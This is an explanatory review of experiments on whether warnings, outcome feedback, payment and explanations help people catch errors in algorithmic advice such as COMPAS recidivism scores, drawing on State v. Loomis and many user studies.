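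An AI's displayed confidence can also affect how people judge their own ability. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the confidence that an AI displayed. This can make their self-assessment more or less accurate, depending on how confident they were to begin with. For example, if someone is right 60% of the time but feels 70% sure, seeing an AI display 85% might raise their confidence to 75%, making them more overconfident. Similarly, an underconfident person who sees an even less confident AI may become more underconfident. But an overconfident person's self-assessment may improve if they work with a less confident AI.

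### What *State v. Loomis* required

A warning takes only a few sentences and, unlike percentages and confidence scores, doesn't need a system to produce it. Wisconsin's courts have had to use one since 2016.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to driving a stolen car and evading police. According to ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016), the trial judge cited his high COMPAS risk scores when sentencing him to six years in prison, plus two and a half years for violating his parole. Loomis argued that the sentence violated his right to due process because he could not examine how the company behind COMPAS calculated the scores.

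Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. The trial judge had said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the court concluded that he had given the scores little or no weight. But it limited how judges may use them, according to the opinion published by California Courts (2024). Judges may not use a score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. They must name other factors that independently support the sentence.

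The court also ordered that any presentence report containing a COMPAS assessment carry a written notice of these limits, along with five cautions:

- The company treats COMPAS as proprietary and does not disclose how it weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores come from group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS classifies a disproportionate number of minority offenders as high risk.
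- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and no study has yet validated it for Wisconsin. Risk tools also need constant monitoring as populations change.
- The developers intended COMPAS for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court expected these cautions to help judges decide how much weight to give a score. None includes an accuracy figure, although the opinion discusses several validation studies, so a judge learns that the score could be wrong but not how often. Only the caution about minority offenders distinguishes between defendants, and it doesn't indicate how far to adjust a score.

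The court expects judges to use discretion in each case. Its opinion cites guidance from the state's corrections department, which predicts that staff will disagree with a risk assessment in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the tool does not take into account. Whether this improves accuracy depends on which 10% they choose. Suppose a tool's yes-or-no predictions are right 65% of the time. If staff reversed 10% of the predictions, all of them wrong, accuracy would rise to 75%. If they chose the 10% at random, it would fall to 62%.

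Christopher Slobogin, a criminal justice scholar at Vanderbilt Law School, praised the opinion's detailed treatment of risk tools but doubted that judges could fully follow it. He told ProPublica that, other things being equal, a high score would still make a minimum sentence much less likely.

### Testing the court's warnings

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the court's remedy in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. In their study, 878 American laypeople with jury experience judged defendants from 50 past cases. The researchers knew whether each defendant had reoffended within two years. Participants estimated each defendant's risk, rated their confidence and decided whether to grant bail. In most versions of the experiment, they first decided without seeing the tool's prediction.

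| What participants received | Effect on bail decisions |
|---|---|
| The court's warnings | None, although risk estimates and confidence changed |
| The same warnings in plain language | Essentially the same result |
| Plain warnings and information about the tool's low accuracy | Essentially the same result |
| The court's warnings, without a first decision made alone | None |
| More cases of violent crime, with predictions of either general or violent reoffending | Essentially the same result |
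| Feedback and payment for correct answers | Small and only weakly significant |
| Feedback, payment and strong graphic warnings | Participants followed the advice less, especially when it was closer to the truth |

The court's warnings did not help participants identify the defendants who reoffended. Vaccaro and Waldo's disclaimer, based on the same judgment, also made no significant difference to accuracy.

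The first row shows that participants took some notice of the warnings. As in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, they changed the percentages they gave more readily than their yes-or-no answers. If a court asked judges whether the warnings had affected their view of a score, the judges might therefore say yes, even if the warnings had not changed how any defendant was treated.

The result in the last row is more worrying, because participants became most sceptical of the advice that deserved it least. A uniform loss of trust could produce this pattern. A calibrated tool tends to come closest to the outcome when it predicts a very low or very high risk, and those predictions are often far from people's own estimates. Suppose someone's unaided estimate is 50% and a warning reduces the tool's influence from 0.5 to 0.3. If the tool predicts 10%, the warning moves the final estimate from 30%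 to 38%. If the tool predicts 45%, the warning moves it by only one point. The warning would do the most harm where the tool was most informative, even though the person distrusted every prediction equally.

One significant result among several versions of an experiment could be due to chance, as with Green and Chen's ten tests of reliance, so the finding needs replication. The design also combined graphic warnings with feedback and payment, so it cannot isolate the effect of the graphics.

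A warning that makes people more suspicious could lower their accuracy. Suppose a tool is right in 68 of 100 cases, and an overseer reverses 30% of its wrong predictions and 20% of its right ones. The final decisions are right in 64 cases. Now suppose a warning makes the overseer more willing to object but no better at recognising errors, so that *d′* stays at about 0.32. If the overseer reverses half of the wrong predictions, they will also reverse about 38% of the right ones. They correct 16 errors instead of about ten, but overturn 26 right predictions instead of 14, so the final decisions are right in only 58 cases.

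In these experiments, giving people information about a tool changes how much they rely on it more readily than it helps them choose when to rely on it. Zhang and colleagues' confidence scores helped people make that choice but did not make them more accurate, because their own judgment was no better in the cases where the model was unsure.

### When people can see the mistake

Warnings have worked better when people could recognise the tool's errors for themselves. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 university students to classify images of fictitious tissue samples. Each image contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. An AI labelled 60 samples and was right about 50, but wrong about all ten that were 40% dark and 60% light. Students who looked carefully could see that those ten labels did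 not fit the rule.

One group of students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third got no figure. The groups made similar numbers of errors on the first five misleading samples. On the next five, students without a figure followed the AI's wrong advice more often than before, but students who had read that 20% were wrong did not. The difference between these two groups was significant.

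Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise the risk of error than the accuracy rate. Their first experiment only weakly supports this, because the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly. The evidence for giving people some figure is stronger than the evidence for a particular wording. The students who received no figure gave the most accurate estimate of the AI's error rate, 22% on average against a true rate of 17%, yet they followed its bad advice the most.

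In a second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning about AI errors and biases also helped. When participants later classified samples without the AI, those who had read the warning were less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes. A third experiment added a group that never used the AI. The warning again helped somewhat, but people who had used the AI still made more errors than those who never had.

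The students could check every image against a rule, but someone reading a defendant's profile has no such rule, and a warning cannot give them one.

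## Do outcome feedback and money at stake help?

Neither outcome feedback nor payment for accuracy has reliably made laypeople better at catching a risk tool's errors. Some researchers have revealed the outcome after every answer, since people might learn from past cases which predictions to doubt. Others have paid participants for correct answers, in case people overlook errors because they have little reason to try. One reason feedback hasn't reliably helped is that it takes many outcomes to learn anything about a tool.

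### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose people assume that a tool is right 65% of the time, when it is actually right 75% of the time. To discover this from outcomes, they need about

*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.75 × 0.25)) / (0.75 − 0.65)]²

cases. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives them an 80% chance of noticing the difference. The square roots, 0.477 and 0.433, measure how much results vary from case to case. The top line comes to 1.30. Dividing by 0.10 gives 13, and squaring that gives 169, so they need about 170 cases.

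Participants in these experiments usually see 25 to 50 cases. By the same formula, they would have about a 30% chance of noticing the difference after 50 cases and 16% after 25, even if they kept a perfect tally. Telling 65% from 70% would take about 700 cases.

People also find it hard to learn whether the tool is more accurate than they are, because only the cases in which they disagree with it are informative. In the first study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants initially disagreed with the tool in about 14 of 50 cases, and the tool was right in about nine of those. If they had seen the outcomes, about one participant in five would, by chance, have seen the tool be right in no more than half of the disagreements. Learning which kinds of prediction to distrust is even harder, because a session includes only a few cases of each kind.

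People can learn the base rate more quickly from outcomes, since every case counts towards it. This may be why, when Lin and colleagues' participants had no tool, feedback helped them most with violent crime, where rearrests were rare.

### Seeing the outcome after every answer

In the Feedback condition of their 2019 experiment, Green and Chen showed participants the tool's percentage and, after each answer, the real outcome. This group's average prediction score for defendants was 0.751, compared with 0.774 for people who saw the percentages without outcomes and 0.750 for people with no tool. Feedback therefore removed almost all of the tool's benefit. For loans, the score was 0.779 with outcomes and 0.802 without them. Green and Chen calculate that feedback hurt predictions as much as making the tool 2.5% to 3% less accurate would.

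Participants changed their behaviour almost immediately. They gave the same answer as the tool 43% of the time for the first defendant each participant saw, but only 26% of the time on average for the other 39. After the first case, they answered 0% almost twice as often for defendants and almost three times as often for loans. Green and Chen attribute this to people seeing yes-or-no outcomes and beginning to treat their own predictions the same way.

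Answering 0% for a defendant whose true risk is 30% lowers the average score by 0.09. People who did this for a quarter of such defendants would lose about 0.023 overall, the same gap that Green and Chen found. The tutorial had explained that honest percentages earn the most, but once the outcome is known, an answer of 0% looks exactly right seven times in ten and an answer of 30% never does.

Showing outcomes in batches might avoid the problem. A court could tell judges that, of the last 100 defendants with a predicted risk of 30%, 32 were rearrested. Green and Chen did not test this, but participants in the Update condition seemed to learn from percentages. They gave their own estimate before seeing each prediction, and these first estimates were better than those of people who never saw the tool. Unlike a series of yes-or-no outcomes, a series of percentages shows people what sensible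 forecasts look like.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested whether feedback changed yes-or-no answers. In their second study, participants judged the same 50 defendants as in the first and learned after each one whether he had reoffended. One group saw the cases in the original order. For the other four, the researchers arranged the early cases so that the tool was mostly right, mostly wrong, mostly predicting a new crime or mostly predicting none. They included some exceptions to keep the pattern from being obvious.

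Neither feedback nor the order of the cases significantly changed how often participants revised their answers after seeing the tool's advice. People who began with a run of bad advice behaved much like everyone else. In the speed-dating experiments by Yin and colleagues, by contrast, people followed a model more if it had done well earlier.

Each group had only 20 participants, however, so the study rules out only a large effect and could easily have missed a smaller one. The researchers' later payment study also used groups of 20, and its comparisons with the original 103 participants had a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. If the feedback comparison was equally precise, feedback would have had to raise the share of changed answers from 7.6% to about 13% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A comparison between two groups of 20 would need a difference of about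 seven points for the same chance.

### Feedback and deliberation without a tool

*The Influences of Task Design on Crowdsourced Judgement* (Duan, Ho and Yin, 2022) reports an experiment with much larger groups. In 2021, Mechanical Turk workers estimated the chance that defendants from Broward County would reoffend. A control group only gave estimates. Another group learned after each answer whether the defendant had reoffended, but saw no tool's prediction. Three groups had to think again before giving a final answer. One considered evidence for the opposite conclusion, one judged an otherwise identical defendant of another race, and one spent at least 15 more seconds on the case. The last two groups could revise their answers, one after seeing the majority view of earlier workers and the other after seeing a statistical model's prediction.

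Duan and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with 949 and 910 workers, and converted the estimates to yes-or-no predictions using a 50% cutoff. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the seven groups in either round (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09), and median accuracy was below 60% in every group. The outcome group had little chance to improve by learning the base rate, because about half of the defendants had reoffended. Workers also saw only 32 defendants in the first round and 20 in the second.

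The groups did differ in how readily they predicted a new crime. In the first round, workers who spent 15 more seconds on each case predicted one significantly less often than the control group, but in the second round they predicted one slightly more often. Workers who saw the majority view of earlier workers, who had been harsh, predicted a new crime most often in both rounds. Duan and colleagues suggest that people tended to match whatever feedback they received. The changes affected how readily workers predicted a new crime (response bias), with no clear sign that they improved workers' ability to tell who would commit one (sensitivity).

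The first round also included eight defendants from a set on which black and white workers had previously disagreed sharply. For these defendants, the racial gap in missed reoffenders was smaller among workers who saw the model's predictions than among those who saw outcomes. The researchers had built the model to have similar false positive rates for black and white defendants, so workers who followed it would tend to treat the two groups more alike. Workers who saw outcomes did so only after answering, so the feedback could influence only later cases.

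### A task with a right answer

Feedback worked better in an experiment on estimating numbers of dots. Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025), in *Advised by an Algorithm*, recruited 1,565 people on Mechanical Turk and showed them 16 pictures, each with 942 to 3,084 dots. Participants had 60 seconds to guess the number, too little time to count. They then saw an algorithm's estimate and guessed again. They earned a bonus for both guesses based on how close they were.

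The algorithm counted the dots in three patches near the edges and scaled up to the whole picture. In most of the experiment, the dots were denser in the middle, so the estimates were far too low. Four groups, with 1,263 participants in total, received no help, an explanation of the method, the correct number after each round, or both.

People who learned the correct number moved away from the algorithm's estimates and closer to the truth. The explanation also moved people away from the algorithm's estimates, but it did not improve their guesses. Those who received both did no better than those who received neither. An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2022), reported that the explanation made guesses worse. The later version is more cautious on this point because most of the harm disappears when the researchers exclude implausibly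 low guesses.

People can check how many dots a picture contains. If it contains 2,000 and the algorithm estimated 1,200, the estimate was 800 too low, and the error was not due to luck. After a few rounds in which every estimate is too low, people can be fairly sure that the algorithm is biased.

A defendant's outcome is much weaker evidence about the prediction. Suppose a tool predicts a 30% risk for a group of defendants, and someone wants to know whether their real risk is 30% or 50%. A defendant who stays out of trouble is only weak evidence for 30%, because this happens 70% of the time if the risk is 30% and 50% of the time if it is 50%. Someone who starts out thinking that both are equally likely would need to see the outcomes of about 36 defendants in this group, on average, to become 95% sure that the tool was right, and that many would take up most of a session.

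Even in the dot task, participants may not have learned to judge the algorithm. Biermann and colleagues point out that seeing the correct number after one round also gave people a starting point for the next. Without feedback or an explanation, the algorithm was on average closer to the correct number than participants were in 14 of the 16 rounds. With feedback, participants were closer in 14 of the 16. They had become good at estimating the number of dots, which would improve their final answers whatever they thought of the algorithm.

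The remaining 302 participants saw pictures that alternated between dots crowded in the middle, which the algorithm estimated badly, and evenly spread dots, which it estimated well. They received both the explanation and the correct numbers. Their final guesses were closer to the algorithm's estimates when those estimates were good, which Biermann and colleagues take as some evidence that people can adjust to the quality of advice. But good guesses would be closer to accurate advice even if people ignored it, because both are close to the truth. Weight of advice, which takes people's first guesses into account, would be a better test.

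### Losing trust in a tool after it errs

People who see outcomes also see mistakes, and they may react to these too strongly. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people predicted either how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Some participants first saw the results of a statistical model's forecasts, a person's forecasts (usually their own), or both, while others saw neither. All participants then chose whether the model or the person would determine their bonus in the next part.

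The model was more accurate than people in every study, with people's errors 15% to 29% larger for students and almost twice as large for states. But participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Of those who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model do better. Even they chose it less often than people who had not seen it perform, although the difference was not significant in one study. Seeing the model's results consistently lowered confidence in the model, but seeing a person's larger errors usually did not lower confidence in the person. Dietvorst and colleagues call this reluctance to use a better algorithm *algorithm aversion*.

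Other experiments have found the opposite preference, which Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) call *algorithm appreciation*. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds. Participants moved 45% of the way from their guess to the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from other people.

The two findings are compatible, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues note that participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies who had seen no results also chose the model more often than the person. People therefore seem to start with some trust in algorithms and lose it once they see errors. This would happen quickly with a recidivism tool, because a tool that is right 65% of the time has a 73% chance of making at least one visible mistake in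 its first three cases.

An experiment with rearrest predictions found a similar loss of reliance. Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, analysed the answers of 493 Mechanical Turk workers who judged two sets of 15 defendants with a tool's help. In half of the conditions, participants saw outcomes during the first set. Nobody saw them during the second. Participants who had seen outcomes relied less on the tool in the second set. For example, among those whose tool had often contradicted them, participants who had seen outcomes agreed with it 66% of the time, compared with 76% for those who had not.

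This drop may have been reasonable. Ten of the first 15 defendants were difficult cases on which two equally accurate models gave opposite answers, so one of them had to be wrong each time. The researchers chose which model's prediction to show based on whether it agreed with the participant, so the displayed prediction was right only about half of the time. Participants who saw the outcomes had good reason to doubt the tool, while the others could not know how inaccurate it had been.

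Some errors also lower trust more than others. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people saw 14 images that an AI system had labelled with at most one mistake. In a military security scenario, a serious mistake on the last image lowered trust by 0.9 points more on a five-point scale than a minor one did, although the AI had labelled the other 13 images correctly in both cases. In a social media scenario, there were no significant differences. The study measured stated trust and did not test whether people caught errors, but it suggests that one serious failure could outweigh a long record of success.

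### Paying people to be right

Participants in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues had money at stake and still chose the worse forecaster. In the first study, the model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. In their third study, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested whether different payment schemes would change how people use a risk tool. They repeated their first study with five new groups of 20, each paid under a different scheme. Participants received £2, which they could not lose, plus any bonus.

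| Scheme | Right answer | Wrongly predicting a new crime | Wrongly predicting no new crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +20p | −20p | −20p |
| Costly false positives | +20p | −50p | −10p |
| Costly misses | +20p | −10p | −50p |
| Weak reward for agreement | +10p with the tool, +50p against it | +10p with the tool, −20p against it | +10p with the tool, −20p against it |
| Strong reward for agreement | +10p with the tool, +20p against it | +10p with the tool, −50p against it | +10p with the tool, −50p against it |

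The next table compares the results with those of the original participants, who earned a flat fee. The last column gives the share of reoffenders for whom participants predicted no new crime.

| Scheme | Answers changed after advice | Accuracy | False positive rate | Reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 7.6% | 61.6% | 34.8% | 42.3% |
| Accuracy | 7.4% | 59.6% | 40.3% | 40.4% |
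| Costly false positives | 6.0% | 61.1% | 30.2% | 48.3% |
| Costly misses | 8.6% | 58.4% | 49.0% | 33.5% |
| Weak reward for agreement | 13.8% | 61.3% | 38.5% | 38.9% |
| Strong reward for agreement | 15.5% | 64.5% | 29.6% | 41.8% |

Paying for accuracy did not make people use the advice more, even though following it would have increased their bonus. A participant with 59.6% accuracy would earn about £1.92 over 50 cases, while copying the tool every time would have earned £3.60. The instructions gave the tool's accuracy, so participants could have worked out that copying it would earn them more.

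Unequal penalties changed which mistakes people made. To maximise the bonus, a participant should predict a new crime only above a 70% risk when false positives are penalised more heavily, and above a 30% risk when misses are. People moved in these directions, but not far. Before seeing any advice, they predicted a new crime about seven percentage points less often than the flat-fee group when false positives were penalised more heavily, and 11 points more often when misses were. They did not become better at telling reoffenders from other defendants. Their sensitivity (*d′*) was 0.58 with the flat fee, 0.56 with the heavier penalty for false positives and 0.45 with the heavier penalty for misses.

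Fogliato and colleagues (2022) did not find even this shift. Some of their participants earned 36 cents for correctly predicting a rearrest and 18 cents for correctly predicting none, while others had the rewards reversed. To earn the most, the first group should have predicted a rearrest when they thought its probability was above 33%, and the second when they thought it was above 67%. These cutoffs are close to those in the earlier study. Participants predicted a rearrest in 57% to 59% of cases whatever the rewards, even though 90% of them could state the rewards correctly afterwards. One possible explanation is that people notice a 50p penalty more than a smaller reward for being right. The earlier study also used groups of 20, so the size of its shift is uncertain.

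**Rewards for agreement.** Only the last two schemes led people to change significantly more answers. The size of the reward made no detectable difference, although the two schemes called for different strategies. Let *c* be the chance that the tool is right in a particular case. Going with the tool always earns 10p, so contradicting it pays only if

weak reward: 50(1 − *c*) − 20*c* > 10, or *c* < 57%

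strong reward: 20(1 − *c*) − 50*c* > 10, or *c* < 14%

With the weak reward, participants could earn more by contradicting a prediction even if it was slightly more likely to be right than wrong, whereas with the strong reward they should have copied almost every prediction. They behaved similarly under both, which suggests that they responded to being paid for agreement without working out when it was worth disagreeing.

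Only the strong reward had higher accuracy than the flat fee. The 2.9-point difference could be due to chance, although copying a better tool should raise accuracy. But copying doesn't help with oversight, because someone who always agrees with the tool corrects none of its mistakes. An employer who rewards staff for agreeing with a tool, or penalises them for overrides that turn out badly, may get better average predictions but lose the check that the staff are there to provide.

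### What small payments can show

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue that if immediate money for every answer does not improve people's use of advice, the subtler incentives that judges face will not either. This would follow only if 20p were a stronger motive than a judge's reputation, chances of re-election or concern for the people affected, and it is probably much weaker, though more immediate.

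The experiments show that a modest reward for accuracy did not make people better at spotting errors, as it might have if unpaid participants had the ability but were too careless to use it. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that people wanted to get the answers right even without a reward. Fogliato and colleagues raised their payments after a pilot study on loans found no effect, but they acknowledge that the new amounts may still have been too small. They also question whether bonuses can substitute for the consequences of real decisions.

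Real stakes are also lopsided, unlike those in most of these schemes. A judge may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but not about a jailed one who would have caused no trouble. The scheme with costly misses is the closest match, and its participants wrongly predicted a new crime for almost half of the defendants who did not reoffend. A judge under similar pressure could become harsher without getting better at recognising a bad prediction.

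Higher stakes might still make a judge search harder for facts the tool did not use. Participants could not do this because they had only a short profile.

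## Do explanations help?

When people see only a percentage, they can't tell how the tool reached it. An explanation shows which facts the tool used and how they affected the result. It is meant to help people recognise a bad reason and reject the prediction based on it. Researchers have developed four main kinds, and the table shows what each might look like for an imaginary defendant with a predicted risk of 60%.

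| Kind of explanation | What a user might see |
|---|---|
| List of influential factors | "Raises the risk: four earlier arrests, age 22. Lowers the risk: drug charge." |
| Visible model | The whole formula, with the amount that each fact adds or subtracts |
| Similar cases | Past defendants with similar records, and what each of them did |
| Counterfactual | "With one earlier arrest instead of four, the predicted risk would be low." |

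### Visible formulas and unusual apartments

The largest of these tests used apartment prices, because some pricing mistakes are obvious to an attentive person. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; formally published in 2021) reports four experiments with 3,800 Mechanical Turk workers. Workers estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. They saw eight facts about each apartment, including floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and distance from the subway.

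In the first experiment, most workers also had a model to help them. Some had a model that used only floor area and the number of bathrooms, and others had one that used all eight facts. Some workers in each group saw the model's formula, and the rest saw only its predictions. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for typical apartments, so any differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

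The two-factor formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, however many bedrooms the apartment had. It predicted prices well for ordinary apartments but not for unusual ones. The researchers invented a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment of 726 square feet. Its two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the prediction, nearly as much as doubling the floor area would have. Workers who saw the formula could have figured out why the prediction was so high.

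Workers first practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. They then judged ten typical apartments, followed by two unusual ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate.

Workers who saw the two-factor formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions for typical apartments, so they understood it. But they followed those predictions no more closely than workers who saw only the eight-factor model's predictions, although copying the model would have made them more accurate. For the three-bathroom apartment, workers with a model gave higher prices than workers without one. Among workers with a model, those who saw a formula stayed closer to the inflated prediction than those who did not.

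The next table shows how seeing the formula affected people's ability to correct that prediction. The last column, calculated from the reported test statistics, shows how much closer to the mistaken prediction people stayed when they saw the formula.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing a formula (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | 0.19 |
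| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, close to typical US prices | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | Workers priced every apartment before they knew about the model | 0.01 (not significant) |
| 4, no alert | 397 | Workers did not guess the model's predictions | 0.37 |
| 4, with alert | 403 | The same, with a message pointing out the unusual apartment | 0.00 (not significant) |

The other unusual apartment in the first two experiments was a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment, which the model also overpriced. Workers who saw a formula estimated its actual price less accurately than those who did not, and workers with no model were the most accurate. This apartment was less strange, and seeing a formula did not significantly change how far workers' estimates were from the model's prediction.

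Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, in which people busy reading a formula overlook the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. In the fourth experiment, they tested this by warning some workers in a red message that the combination was unusual and asking them to take it into account. Workers who saw the message corrected the prediction about equally well with or without the formula. The first two experiments also fit this explanation, because workers who saw the longer, eight-factor formula made the largest errors on typical apartments.

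However, the message did more than reduce overload, because people also learned from it what was wrong and what to do about it. It would also have helped people who had noticed the three bathrooms but assumed that such a clear formula must handle them properly. Seeing the formula may also have taught people to estimate prices as the model did. In a pilot for the third experiment, workers who saw the two-factor formula began to give prices close to the model's before they saw its prediction. People who learn a model's rule this way are likely to repeat its mistakes.

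The alert helped people in both groups by drawing attention to the apartment rather than explaining the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases automatically. A court could use one to flag defendants unlike those in a risk tool's records. But a judge would still have to decide whether the tool's prediction was too high or too low, which is harder than seeing that a one-bedroom apartment doesn't need three bathrooms.

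### Explaining a risk score

In their 2019 experiment, Green and Chen gave one group of participants a list of facts that had notably raised or lowered the prediction. The list included each fact that changed the log-odds of the bad outcome by at least 0.1, which is about two percentage points for someone with a 30% risk. The researchers hoped the list would also stop people from double-counting facts the tool had already used.

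The list did not significantly improve predictions. Participants judging loans relied on the tool more in cases where it scored better, though this could be due to chance. Participants judging defendants relied on it less in such cases, but the list probably did not cause this, because the same pattern appeared among people who saw only the percentage. The list also did not eliminate the racial gap in how far participants departed from the tool's predictions. Double-counting may contribute to that gap.

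Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, compared factor lists with counterfactuals as explanations. Their tool, trained on ProPublica's Broward County data, had an AUC of 0.68. They used answers from 559 Mechanical Turk workers, who each rated 30 defendants' risk of reoffending from 0 to 10. A control group saw only the defendants' profiles, and everyone else also saw the tool's score.

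Two groups saw lists of factors, one complete and the other limited to the most important fact in each direction. Another two groups saw three counterfactuals for each defendant. These were altered versions of the defendant's profile that would have changed the tool's rating, either from high risk to a lower level or from a lower level to high risk. The "diverse" version could change any of the tool's six facts, while the "selective" version could change only age, earlier convictions and the seriousness of the charge.

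The table shows each group's prediction score and its gain. The gain is the group's improvement over the control group's score, divided by the gap between the control group's score and the tool's score of 0.80.

| What participants saw with the profile | Prediction score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's score alone | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Score and complete factor list | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Score and top factor in each direction | 0.75 | 0.47 |
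| Score and diverse counterfactuals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Score and selective counterfactuals | 0.74 | 0.38 |

Participants performed no better with any of the explanations than with the score alone. They found most of the explanations moderately useful, but those who found them more useful did not perform better. The tool had more influence on participants for whom it had been more accurate, but explanations cannot be the reason, because this was true in all five groups, including the one that received no explanation.

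Participants who saw diverse counterfactuals did significantly better than those who saw the score alone in cases where the tool's score turned out to be a false positive or a false negative. This does not by itself show that they could detect errors, because anyone who follows a tool less will do better in the cases where it was wrong. Suppose a tool correctly gives a group of defendants an 80% risk of rearrest, and a person answers 60% for all of them instead of copying the tool. The person's prediction score rises from 0.36 to 0.64 for the defendants who are not rearrested, and falls from 0.96 to 0.84 for those who are. The second group is four times as large, so the average score falls by 0.04. Participants with diverse counterfactuals did no better overall than the score-only group, which suggests that any improvement where the tool was wrong was offset by worse answers where it was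 right.

Participants' comments show why counterfactuals can be hard to use. One participant complained that the counterfactuals showed what would have changed the tool's rating but did not explain the rating itself. Others found the altered profiles too different from the real defendant to be relevant. Some used them sensibly, for example by lowering the rating of a defendant who was close to the age at which the tool would have given a lower score. One participant noticed that the tool would have lowered a defendant's score if he had had more juvenile charges. That looks like a bad reason for a lower score, although the altered profile may also have differed in other ways.

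Relative to the tool's scores, participants rated black defendants lower than white ones, the opposite of what Green and Chen found. The gap was 0.15 points on the ten-point scale when participants saw only the score and 0.59 when they also saw diverse counterfactuals. One participant said they deliberately lowered black defendants' scores because they expected the algorithm to be racist. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that public debate about biased algorithms had made people more wary.

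### When an explanation reveals gender

An explanation might be most useful if it shows that a model relies on something it shouldn't, such as gender. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) tested this with 600 people recruited through Prolific. Participants read 14 short biographies, each with an AI recommendation, and decided whether the person was a professor or a teacher. They earned a bonus for each correct answer.

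The researchers built two models that gave the same recommendations for these biographies but used different words to reach them. One used words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other used words that predict gender, such as "husband" and "wife". One group of participants saw the job-related words highlighted, another saw the gendered words highlighted, and a third saw no explanation.

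Participants who saw gendered words rated the AI's fairness at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.5 among those who saw job-related words. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas article by Gallaga, reports that they also overrode the AI more often, by 4.5 percentage points. But they were no better at choosing which recommendations to override. Accuracy was 58.0% with gendered words, 56.9% with job-related words and 59.5% without an explanation, and these differences were not significant. People who considered the AI very unfair overrode about half of its recommendations, while those who considered it very fair overrode about a third. Among participants who saw gendered words, the share of overrides that were correct was about the same regardless of how fair they thought the AI was.

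The choice of biographies helps explain this. Twelve of the 14 recommendations fitted the stereotype that men are professors and women are teachers, and six of those twelve were wrong. Someone who rejected all twelve because the AI seemed sexist would have corrected six mistakes and made six new ones. The highlighted words were good evidence that the model used gender, but they did not show which of its recommendations were wrong.

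Overriding the AI more often did change who the errors harmed. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of the female professors for teachers, but only 21.9% of the male professors. Explanations that showed gendered words cut this gap from about 19 percentage points to 10, partly because participants mistook more of the male professors for teachers. Explanations that showed job-related words looked reasonable but widened the gap. People who saw them corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes about men and more often overrode correct recommendations about women.

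Most risk tools don't use race directly, so an explanation of a risk score would normally list only facts that seem relevant, such as earlier arrests. If people respond as they did to the job-related words, such a list could make them more willing to accept a prediction based on biased arrest records. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that explanations helped people detect direct bias but not bias that came through related facts. The parole experiment by Daish and colleagues suggests that telling people about an AI's bias may not solve the problem either.

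### Mazes, where explanations worked

The strongest evidence that explanations help comes from a task in which people could check the AI's answer. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, showed people mazes with four possible exits, only one of them reachable from the start. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its proposed route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, this route went through a wall.

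The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. In their first study, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no clear difference in small or medium-sized mazes. In the largest, 50-by-50 mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall. Checking whether a marked line crosses a wall is much quicker than solving a maze of that size.

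Three more studies supported this account by changing the effort or the reward:

- When the AI described the route in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong answers about as often as when they had no explanation. Following the words through the maze took too much effort.
- When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the wrong answers fooled anyone. Only 15 people saw this version.
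- When the bonus for a correct answer was 50 cents instead of one cent, people accepted fewer wrong answers.

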